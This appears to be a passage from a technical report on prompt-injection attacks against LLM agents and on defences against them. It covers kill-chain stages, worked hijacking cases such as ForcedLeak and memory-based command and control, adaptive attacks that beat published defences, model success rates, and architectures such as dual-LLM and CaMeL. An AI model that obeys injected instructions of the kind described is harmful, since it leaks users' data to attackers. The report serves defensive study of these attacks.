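- The agent changes a number that outsiders can see. Meged's last attack on Claude Code used public download counters.
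- The agent gives outsiders a way in. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, list an attack on the coding agent Devin that exposed a service to outsiders.

Willison found that vendors usually fix such leaks by closing the channel that leaked the data. This stops the known theft, but the model will still follow injected instructions if another channel is available.

Lists of approved destinations can also go out of date. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, described by Brodt and colleagues, the list included a web domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy the domain for $5 and receive customer records there.

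### The promptware kill chain

Willison's and Meta's tests describe an agent at one moment, but an attack can last for weeks and spread to other agents. Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, compare such attacks to malware and call them promptware. They borrow the idea of a kill chain, a sequence of stages at which a defender might interrupt an attack. For the office assistant, their seven stages would look like this:

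1. Initial access: a stranger's email enters the context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse, which is known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model find out which files and tools it can use, and choose the next step accordingly.
4. Persistence: the text survives the session, in the mailbox or in the assistant's memory.
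5. Command and control: the assistant repeatedly fetches new instructions from a page that the attacker edits.
6. Lateral movement: the assistant copies the injection into the manager's summary, and the manager's own assistant reads it.
7. Actions on the objective: the assistant sends out confidential files or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. They don't need reconnaissance if they already know the product. "Privilege" here means the model's willingness to act, not the permissions in the harness, so an injection may not need a jailbreak to make the office assistant forward a summary, which it does every day. Command and control, however, requires both persistence and an agent that fetches text from the internet.

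Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. An injection in an old email returns only when a search or request retrieves that email. Some products, including ChatGPT and Gemini, can add saved notes about the user to every conversation, so an injection in those notes returns each time, whatever the user asks.

In October 2024, a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's saved memories to keep checking GitHub issues for new commands. This was the first known case of command and control through prompts alone. The second was the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, published in January 2026. ChatMate later gave its attacker a similar two-way connection. Attackers who can run code usually don't need such methods, because they can install ordinary malware and stop using the model.

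The team applied the stages to 36 attacks between February 2023 and January 2026. Four or more stages were involved in none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. (The total is 22, although the figure in the paper's abstract is "at least twenty-one".) No attack involved more than five.

Attacks have become more elaborate, but the number of stages counted overstates the change. The team chose prominent cases, many of which were researchers' demonstrations. The team also counted an email waiting in a searchable mailbox as persistence, so EchoLeak has four stages even though it needed only one email and one question from the employee. Lateral movement is better evidence of change because the attack has to reach another agent, user or application. It appeared in none of the 2023 cases and in eight of the 21 most recent ones.

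### Measuring the distance to a harmful action

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a measure of how well protected a particular agent is, which the kill chain lacks. This measure, the privilege-escalation distance, is the length of the shortest path from untrusted input to privileged action. For the office assistant it was three arrows, from a stranger's message to an outgoing email.

The measure helps find forgotten routes. If the company adds a check on outgoing mail, that path grows to four arrows. But if the Python sandbox has network access, a second path runs from the message to the context, then to a Python call and a network request. This path has three arrows, so the distance for the whole assistant is still three.

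Its weakness is that it counts every check equally. Suppose the sandbox has no network access and the model follows one injected email in five, about the rate at which LivePI's email attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex. The distance is four whether the company adds a poor filter, which misses half of the harmful messages, or a good one, which misses 1%.

Weighting the arrows can show the difference. If *q* is the share of attacks that get past an arrow, its weight can be the negative logarithm of *q*:

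$$\text{weighted distance} = \sum_i -\log_2 q_i = -\log_2 \prod_i q_i$$

An arrow that stops no attacks then adds zero to a path's length, and one that stops half of them adds one. The shortest path is the one on which an attack is most likely to succeed.

| Filter on outgoing mail | Arrows | Attacks that succeed | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 20% | 2.3 |
| Misses half | 4 | 10% | 3.3 |
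| Misses 1% | 4 | 0.2% | 9.0 |

The weights are reliable only if the attacks used to measure them are as strong as the ones the agent will face. If an attacker can revise a message until it passes the filter, the true value of *q* may be close to 1, and the filter gives almost no protection. Multiplying the rates is also valid only if each rate holds for the attacks that passed the earlier arrows. For example, a text that hijacks the model may be more likely than other attacks to pass a filter built on a similar model.

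OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) proposes measuring the "maximum completed effect", the worst thing an agent can do before another independent decision is required, instead of counting steps. For the office assistant with an unrestricted mail sender, this is the theft of any document the employee can search. If a person has to approve every message to an outsider, the worst completed effect might be sending the manager a false total. The measure shows what a barrier protects, but the analyst still has to judge whether the barrier works and whether the person approving messages reads them.

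### What published threat models trust

All of these methods require an analyst to decide which inputs and components are untrusted, and published threat models differ on this. The table below compares four defences and a general reference design from Dehghantanha and Homayoun. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues, labels data by its source and secrecy. AgentSentry, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reruns the model with suspicious content removed to see whether it still proposes the same action. APEX compares each action with a contract derived from the user's request. ScopeGate, from Mellafe Zuvic, checks the arguments of each tool call against the operator's rules.

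| Component | FIDES | AgentSentry | APEX | ScopeGate | Reference design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trusted, but makes mistakes | Honest provider; attackers can influence the model | Attackers can influence it | Untrusted, even if its weights are poisoned | Weights trusted, output untrusted |
| User request | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Not used in the decision | Untrusted |
| Tool descriptions | Trusted | Trusted | Registered interfaces trusted, skill text untrusted | Trusted as part of the tools | Plugins may be malicious |
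| Document index | Internal database trusted | Content from outside untrusted | Content untrusted | Content untrusted | Company's own index trusted |
| Memory | Not specified | Notes from outside untrusted | Attackers can alter it | Not specified | Attackers can alter it |
| Harness | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

A "trusted" component here is one the design depends on, whether or not it is reliable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place a company's own document index in the trusted computing base because a poisoned index would undermine the whole system. Part of their survey covers attacks that poison the index.

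Wang and colleagues found that most research treats retrieved data as trusted, but themselves class it as only partially trusted. The difference matters for a supplier's file that an employee has saved on the shared drive. In Costa and colleagues' example, a search of a corporate database returns trusted information. If the supplier's file were also labelled trusted, any instruction inside it would be too. FIDES can label individual items differently, but someone first has to record that the file came from outside.

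FIDES and AgentSentry both trust tool descriptions, so their threat models exclude tool poisoning. AgentSentry's AgentDojo tests recorded no successful attacks, but they can't show what would happen if a malicious MCP server wrote a tool description. APEX treats skill text as untrusted but relies on its register of tools and their effects. An attacker who corrupted the register could presumably make a harmful tool look harmless.

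Most of these designs have difficulty with the false total in the manager's summary. AgentSentry counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out an unauthorised action, and the employee did authorise this email. The APEX paper excludes similar cases from its threat model, where the user authorises a reply based on an email thread and the attacker controls only what the reply says. ScopeGate can confirm that the manager is an approved recipient, but it cannot check whether the total is right. FIDES could mark the summary as based on strangers' mail, but an accurate summary of the same mailbox would carry the same mark.

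Of the three, ScopeGate relies least on the model, so it needs a sound list of permitted values. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no entry come from a model's output, even indirectly. If an assistant copies a bank account from a forged supplier form into the approved list, ScopeGate will later allow payments to that account.

Customer-service agents need different assumptions because the user may be the attacker. FIDES and AgentSentry assume an honest user, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat user input as untrusted.

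All five designs trust the harness, yet many of the most serious failures described earlier began there. OpenClaw gave strangers in a group chat the user's role, Gemini CLI trusted configuration files from outsiders, and Cursor ran commands that its own agent wrote. A defence can meet every guarantee in its paper and still fail in a product with one of these faults. APEX explicitly excludes effects that bypass its registered interfaces, so if it approves a change to a settings file and the editor later runs a command from that file, its guarantee does not cover the command.

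### The three architectures compared

The threat models also have to allow for differences between the architectures:

| | Tool-use agent | Retrieval pipeline | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the injection | Anyone who can email the user, edit a page the agent opens or supply a tool | Anyone whose text gets into the store | Authors of repositories, packages and data files, or anyone who can open an issue |
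| When it takes effect | When the agent reads it | When a question matches it | When the agent reads it, or later when another program runs a file the agent wrote |
| How long it lasts | One session, unless the agent saves it or reads the source again | Until someone removes the document | As long as the altered file or installed program remains |
| What it can reach | Every connected service, with the user's permissions | The answer and everything else in the context | Everything the sandbox permits, and any program that acts on the agent's files |
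| How data usually leaves | Messages, web requests and public posts | Links and images in the answer | Network connections, published output and files that other programs read |

A plain retrieval pipeline gives an attacker the least direct power because it can only produce an answer. However, one planted document can reach many employees, while an email usually reaches one person's assistant. Code execution gives an attacker the most power, and the attack can continue after the model has stopped running.

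How a company can remove an injection depends on where it persists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish persistence in a session, an index, a workspace, a memory, an access token and an update channel. Ending the session removes an injection that exists only in the context. If the injection is in an index, someone has to find and delete the planted document, and if it is in a workspace, someone has to check the files the agent changed. If the attacker has stolen an access token, the company has to revoke the token, because cleaning up the text doesn't help.

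An injection can also move from one architecture to another. A supplier might email a file containing a hidden instruction, which an employee saves on the shared drive, where the document search indexes it. Months later, the office assistant retrieves the passage with the instruction and writes a Python program that follows it. Each step looks like normal work. A check based only on which tool returned the text would treat the file as untrusted when it arrived by email, but treat the same text as trusted when the document search returned it.

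## Separating instructions from data inside the model

The simplest defence to add is to try to make the model itself tell trusted text from untrusted text, without changing the agent's tools, permissions or loop. Developers mark the untrusted text, train the model to rank instructions by their source, or run a separate detector over incoming text before the model reads it. David C describes these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

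### Why databases could separate commands from data

A parameterised query, the standard fix for SQL injection, runs in two stages. The database first parses the programmer's command, which has an empty slot for the visitor's text, and chooses a plan, such as finding every customer whose name equals the contents of the slot. It then reads the visitor's text and compares it with the names. Even if the text looks like a command, the database only searches for a customer with that name. This protection works for any text, including new kinds of attack, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

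Hardware can enforce a similar rule. David C gives the example of the Memory Tagging Extension in ARM processors, which tags memory with its purpose and enforces the separation.

A language model has only one stage, in which all the earlier tokens help to determine the next:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The system prompt, the user's request, a stranger's email and the markers between them are all part of the token sequence $x_1$ to $x_t$. A marker changes the model's output probabilities, and training can make that change very large, but no step in the calculation prevents the email's words from influencing the next tool call. Blocking their influence completely would also prevent the office assistant from summarising the email.

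The argument shows that models offer no guarantee of keeping instructions separate from data, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. A model without that guarantee might still resist nearly all of them. David C worries that companies will build as if they had the guarantee. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL and few of those sites were protected. The defaults changed only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

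### Marking untrusted text

The basic form of marking uses delimiters. The harness puts a tag before and after each tool result, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything between the tags as data. An attacker who knows the tag can write a closing tag in the middle of an email, so the rest appears to be outside the marked area. The harness can prevent this by removing copies of the tag from incoming text or choosing a new random tag for each session.

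Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed stronger versions in 2024 under the name spotlighting. In one, called datamarking, the harness inserts a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, so the whole passage is marked, not just its edges. In another, the harness converts the text to Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, and the system prompt tells the model to decode the text but not follow any instructions in it. The attacker can't undo either step, because the harness applies it after the text arrives.

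In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%. The tests covered summarization and question answering with a fixed set of attacks. Encoding also has a drawback, since weaker models make mistakes when they decode long documents.

Even a perfect mark only identifies a passage's source, and the model can still act on the passage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to competition for the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. An injection can draw attention away from the system prompt even when the separators are intact. Marking also doesn't protect against a supplier's false figure for Project X, because the assistant is supposed to use the supplier's figures.

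### Training models to rank instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to follow the ranking of roles described at the start of this report. The training changes the model's weights but not its input. Some training examples contain a low-ranking instruction that fits the user's request, and the model learns to follow it. Others contain one that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent. If a user asks for a summary of an email that includes an order to forward the inbox, the correct answer is the summary the model would have written without the order. The trained model also resisted kinds of attack that the team had left out of the training, but it refused some harmless requests.

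StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published in the same year, combines a stricter input format with training. Its front end marks the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens, and deletes any imitation of them from the data. Outsiders therefore cannot forge the boundary, much as with a parameterised query. Chen and colleagues then trained the model on examples with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct answer responds only to the real instruction. Because the model learns this behaviour, it is not guaranteed. StruQ stopped almost all hand-written attacks, but attacks that used the model's internals to search for effective wording still often succeeded.

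SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping team, also shows the model what not to do. Each training input *x* contains an injection and comes with two answers, $y_w$, which does what the user asked, and $y_l$, which obeys the injection. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy from before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The value falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the copy. SecAlign reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training data.

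These methods depend on which attacks the developers think to include. OpenAI now generates attacks with GPT-Red, a model that sends a prompt, observes how the target responds and tries again. In tests on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI trains each new production model against GPT-Red's attacks.

The results are much better for direct injection than for indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. One likely reason is that a user's attempt to override a developer's rule openly conflicts with it, whereas the agent needs tool results to do its job, and an injection inside one may resemble a normal part of that job.

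A ranking also can't help if the harness gives a stranger's text the wrong role, as OpenClaw did in group chats.

### Screening text with a detector

A detector reads incoming text before the agent's model does and labels it safe or unsafe. The harness can then remove an unsafe passage, warn the model or stop the task. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, built a detector for retrieval systems. It reads the user's question together with the retrieved passages. The question matters because an instruction to delete all previous output is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article.

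Rai used a large model to generate and label 5,233 examples of questions and passages. A second large model, from a different family, labelled them without access to the first model's labels, and the labels matched on 95% of the examples. Rai then trained a small model of about half a billion parameters on examples from that 95%. A separate test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in another.

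| Detector | Attacks caught | Pairs with both contexts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 75% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 54% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 27% |

Meta's Prompt-Guard caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless texts, many of which contained ordinary instructions. Rai's detector flagged only 2.6% of the harmless texts, but even that could be a nuisance. If one passage in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 passages the detector would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 2,600 harmless ones, which is about 26 false alarms for every real attack it caught.

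Rai's training and test examples also came from the same generator, which makes the test easier than real use. When Rai tried the detector on PoisonedRAG, whose passages contain falsehoods instead of instructions, it caught almost none of them. Rai doesn't claim that the detector can resist an attacker who adapts to it.

A keyword filter is even easier to evade. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. Deleting the parts of a page's code that a browser doesn't display is more useful, and ordinary software can do it without judging what those parts say. Rai cites a web survey by Khodayari and colleagues that found 15,300 injections, about 70% of them in such parts. An attacker can instead put the injection in the visible text, but human visitors may then notice it.

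### What happened when attackers adapted

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The defences included spotlighting, StruQ, a later version of SecAlign and several detectors. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and kept revising them, whereas earlier tests typically counted how many attacks from a fixed list still worked. Their automated program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. Depending on the defence, the program used the model's gradients (calculations showing which changes to the text would help most), reinforcement learning or a search in which another language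 model rewrote the most promising texts. The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked the defended models.

The adaptive attacks bypassed all twelve defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates close to zero. The rate was over 95% against spotlighting and 96% against the version of SecAlign. One detector, PIGuard, did better than the rest, but 71% of attacks still got past it. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

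Part of the gap comes from how researchers tested defences. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey used automated optimisation, while evaluations of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates. They warn that this creates a "false sense of security". A model that has learned to reject the phrases in those templates will score well even if it has not learned to separate instructions from data.

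Benchmark tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks state the whole task in the user's prompt, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore whatever its tools return. Their benchmark, AgentPI, includes tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads, for example by following a configuration file. None of the eight defences they tested on it combined strong, explainable protection with full usefulness and speed. Defences that operated only on the text added little overhead but failed against sophisticated attacks.

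Nasr and colleagues let their attackers try many times, and some attackers could see the model's internals or a detector's confidence scores. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback. The study therefore shows that these defences guarantee no minimum level of protection, but its success rates don't predict how often an ordinary attack will succeed. However, an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it before sending anything to a victim.

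### Results for recent models

AI companies now publish injection test results with new models, often giving the chance that at least one of several repeated attempts succeeds. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July comparison of Claude Opus 5 with other models. OpenAI published the figures for GPT-6 Astra in September in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

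| Model | Test | Attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's comparison | 15 | 5.5% |
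| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's comparison | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's comparison | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic's comparison | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's comparison | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's comparison | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's comparison, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ, so this table is not a sound basis for ranking GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 5. Within each company's own comparison, the newer model is clearly better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

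OpenAI's comparison used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security. The attacks targeted agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, and aimed to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. Gray Swan collects such attacks in public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large contest in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Contests produce more inventive attacks than a list of templates, but the attacks are fixed once they are in a benchmark, so it can't measure what a contestant would achieve after a week of working on the new model.

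OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with its own GPT-Red attacks. The model resisted 99.79% of the indirect ones, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The corresponding figure for Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%. The tests differ in other ways, but a model trained against one attacker will probably resist that attacker better than unfamiliar ones.

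The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the agent's surroundings matter. The model failed 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when operating a screen, but had no failures in 200 attempts at constrained coding. The coding result is good, but it doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. A true failure rate of 1.5% would still produce no failures in 200 independent attempts about 5% of the time.

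### How repeated attempts add up

Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can try many times. By the formula used earlier for coding agents, an attack that works 1% of the time has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 people whose assistants have a failure rate of 0.2% can expect to hijack about 20 of the assistants.

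Real attempts are rarely independent, and measured success rates rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if attempts were independent. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6%. For Claude Opus 5, a rate of 0.2% per attempt would give 3.0% over 15 independent attempts, while Anthropic measured 2.0%.

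The reason is probably that an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.98^{100}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) \approx 0.43$$

This is well below 63%, but a company whose agent works in the vulnerable half still faces an 87% chance. The formula also assumes that the attacker repeats the same kind of attempt without learning from failures. Attackers who revise their text after each failure, as in the study by Nasr and colleagues, can raise their success rate as they go.

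### What a lower rate is still worth

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still make many attacks too laborious to be worthwhile. An attacker needs five attempts on average at a 20% success rate and 500 at 0.2%. The crude injections that Google found on the open web had apparently taken little work, and a well-trained model will probably ignore most of them.

More attempts also give the defender more chances to notice an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their text, and their failed tool calls may reveal them early. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the company blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages. The attacker's chance of success is then about 10%, compared with 63% if they could make 100 attempts. Blocking senders doesn't help against someone who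 sends a single message to each of many companies, or who has already perfected the attack on a private copy of the product.

How low the rate must be depends on what the agent can do. A 0.2% chance of a misleading summary may be acceptable when the same chance of an unauthorised payment is not. David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The article also includes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would then have no more access to the company's files than the stranger does, whether or not the model can recognise an injection.

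## Separating planning from the reading of untrusted content

If the office assistant lost its privileges whenever it opened a stranger's email, it couldn't send the summary the employee wanted. It could instead choose its actions before opening the email, or have a second model with no tools read it. Either way, text that might contain an injection doesn't reach the planner, the component that chooses the actions.

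Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose agents that can do less.

### Six design patterns

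An action-selector agent translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot, for example, might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. Text from outsiders can't influence the model because no tool result returns to it. The pattern suits only tasks that the developers foresaw, and it can't summarise mail, which the model would have to read. A malicious user can still choose any action on the list.

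In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the harness runs only those calls. The model may read the results, for example to write the text of an email, but it can't add a call. This works when the steps can be planned from the request alone, though an attacker can still alter the contents of the planned calls.

The protection also depends on what carries out the steps. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) write that this component can be ordinary code, a small model or a complete agent with its own loop. An injection could hijack such an agent mid-step, so they recommend giving it only the tools that the current step needs.

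The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a restricted answer. Code or another model then combines the answers. When the task is to collect a month's invoices, for example, each model returns only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself included but can't affect how the others are handled. Isolation in retrieval pipelines works in much the same way, and both approaches have difficulty with questions that require comparing documents.

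Simon Willison proposed a more general version, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the answer. The pattern is enough for most office tasks, but an attacker can still corrupt the stored answer.

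In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program before any of it runs. The program can include conditions and calls to quarantined models. It can handle more complicated tasks than a list of calls can, but it is also vulnerable to false values.

Context minimisation deletes text once it is no longer needed. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the harness deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the query's results. The demand for a discount is no longer in the context, although it could have affected the query. This pattern mainly addresses injections in the user's prompt, and an injection in the database would still reach the model.

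### One request, three designs

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to summarise this week's mail about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails is from a stranger and contains instructions for the assistant to forward the project's mail to an outside address and to report that a supplier has new bank details.

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the stranger's email also chooses the next tool call. If it follows the instructions in the email, it sends the project's mail to the attacker and the false bank details to the manager.

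A plan-then-execute assistant first plans three steps: search this week's mail for Project X, summarise the results, and send the summary to the manager's address. The model reads the stranger's email only while it writes the summary. Even if the model follows instructions in that email, the plan contains only one outgoing message, and its recipient is already set.

In a dual-LLM assistant, the privileged model requests the search and receives only the name MAIL, under which the results are stored. It calls the quarantined model to summarise MAIL and receives the name SUMMARY. It then calls the mail sender with the manager's address and SUMMARY, and the harness inserts the summary text just before sending.

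| | Ordinary agent | Plan-then-execute | Dual LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the stranger's email | The model that chooses the calls | The same model, after it has fixed the plan | A model without tools |
| Can the email add a message to the attacker? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it change the recipient of the summary? | Yes | No, because the plan contains the address | No, because the privileged model supplies the address |
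| Can it put false bank details in the summary? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dual-LLM design has an advantage over plan-then-execute when the plan has to change partway through a task. If the harness reports that a search found nothing, the privileged model can try another search without having read any mail. If a plan-then-execute assistant revises its plan after reading the mail, an injection in that mail can influence the new plan.

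Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a message to the right person can do harm, for example if it contains sensitive data hidden in invisible characters.

### Why false values survive a sound plan

The difference between the designs can be put in symbols. Let *q* be the user's request, $r_i$ the result of the *i*-th tool call and $a_t$ the *t*-th call. An ordinary agent's model *M* chooses each call after reading all the earlier results:

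$$a_t = M(q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

A planning agent's model produces a plan *p* from the request alone, and the plan then determines the calls:

$$p = M(q), \qquad a_t = p_t(r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

The results can fill gaps in a planned call or select a branch that *p* already contains, but they can't add a call. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity. The results can still be false, and the plan has to use them because the employee wanted to know what was in the mail.

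An injection can sometimes steal data by changing a stored value, without making a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare planning agents with reference versions that run the same plan but never follow instructions in outside text. In one example, the plan reads a secret and an attacker's email, then sends the email's text back to the attacker. The injection replaces the stored email with the secret, so the plan's own reply sends the secret to the attacker. The attack fails if the harness discards whatever the injected program writes.

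In a dual-LLM design, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but that answer may draw on anything the model has read. Designers should therefore keep secrets out of any question to that model whose answer will go to an outsider.

A plan also offers little protection if its tools are too flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to one command for finding files and another for moving them. If the plan leaves the arguments open, an injection could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive. The defence in *IPIGuard* (2025) plans tool calls as a graph and fills in unknown arguments later. It faces the same problem when the attacker needs only tools that the user's task already uses.

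### CaMeL: a plan written as code

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with checks on where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls.
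3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns the answer in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records the sources of every value and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written as ordinary code examines the tool, the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

One of their sample programs reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends a message about a meeting to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel may get the quarantined model to return a different address. This leaves the program unchanged, but the records show that the address came from the channel, so a rule against untrusted recipients blocks the message. The rule would also block the message if the address really were Bob's, because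 it can check where the address came from but not whether it is correct.

Records of origin don't protect against the false bank details in the Project X summary because an accurate summary of the same mail would have the same record, as with FIDES.

### Criticisms of CaMeL and proposed changes

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks and attributes many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted input as equally risky. It proposes a basic check for read-only actions, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own environment, and full checks only for irreversible or external actions.

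Tallam and Miller also object that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, which might include pasted text, and doesn't inspect the final answer. They propose filters for both, but adaptive attackers have beaten many such filters. Running two models is also slow. They estimate that the quarantined model can take more than ten seconds to check ten emails. They suggest reusing stored plans for common requests, but report only internal tests of the savings.

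CaMeL can also leak information without sending it in a message. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the visits learns the number. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies two further gaps. CaMeL doesn't track a condition's influence when the program skips the branch, although skipping it can reveal whether the condition was true. The interpreter also runs inside an ordinary retry loop that the tracking doesn't cover.

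Nikolaou and colleagues criticise CaMeL for checking one call at a time, and only while the program is running. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, a plan that omits the approval step could complete a long investigation before CaMeL blocks the disconnection. CaMeLoT instead converts the plan into a representation of all its possible paths and checks them before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the problem to the privileged model, which repairs the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

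#### When one agent instructs another

The most serious flaw appears when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the applicants' details from a database agent, wrote a summary and asked a notification agent to send it. All three agents ran CaMeL, without additional rules on data.

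The database contained an injection, which the first two agents correctly kept away from their privileged models. But the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treated the instructions as its user's request, so its privileged model read the injection and planned an extra email to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, separates the instructions one agent sends another from the accompanying data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the names of the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

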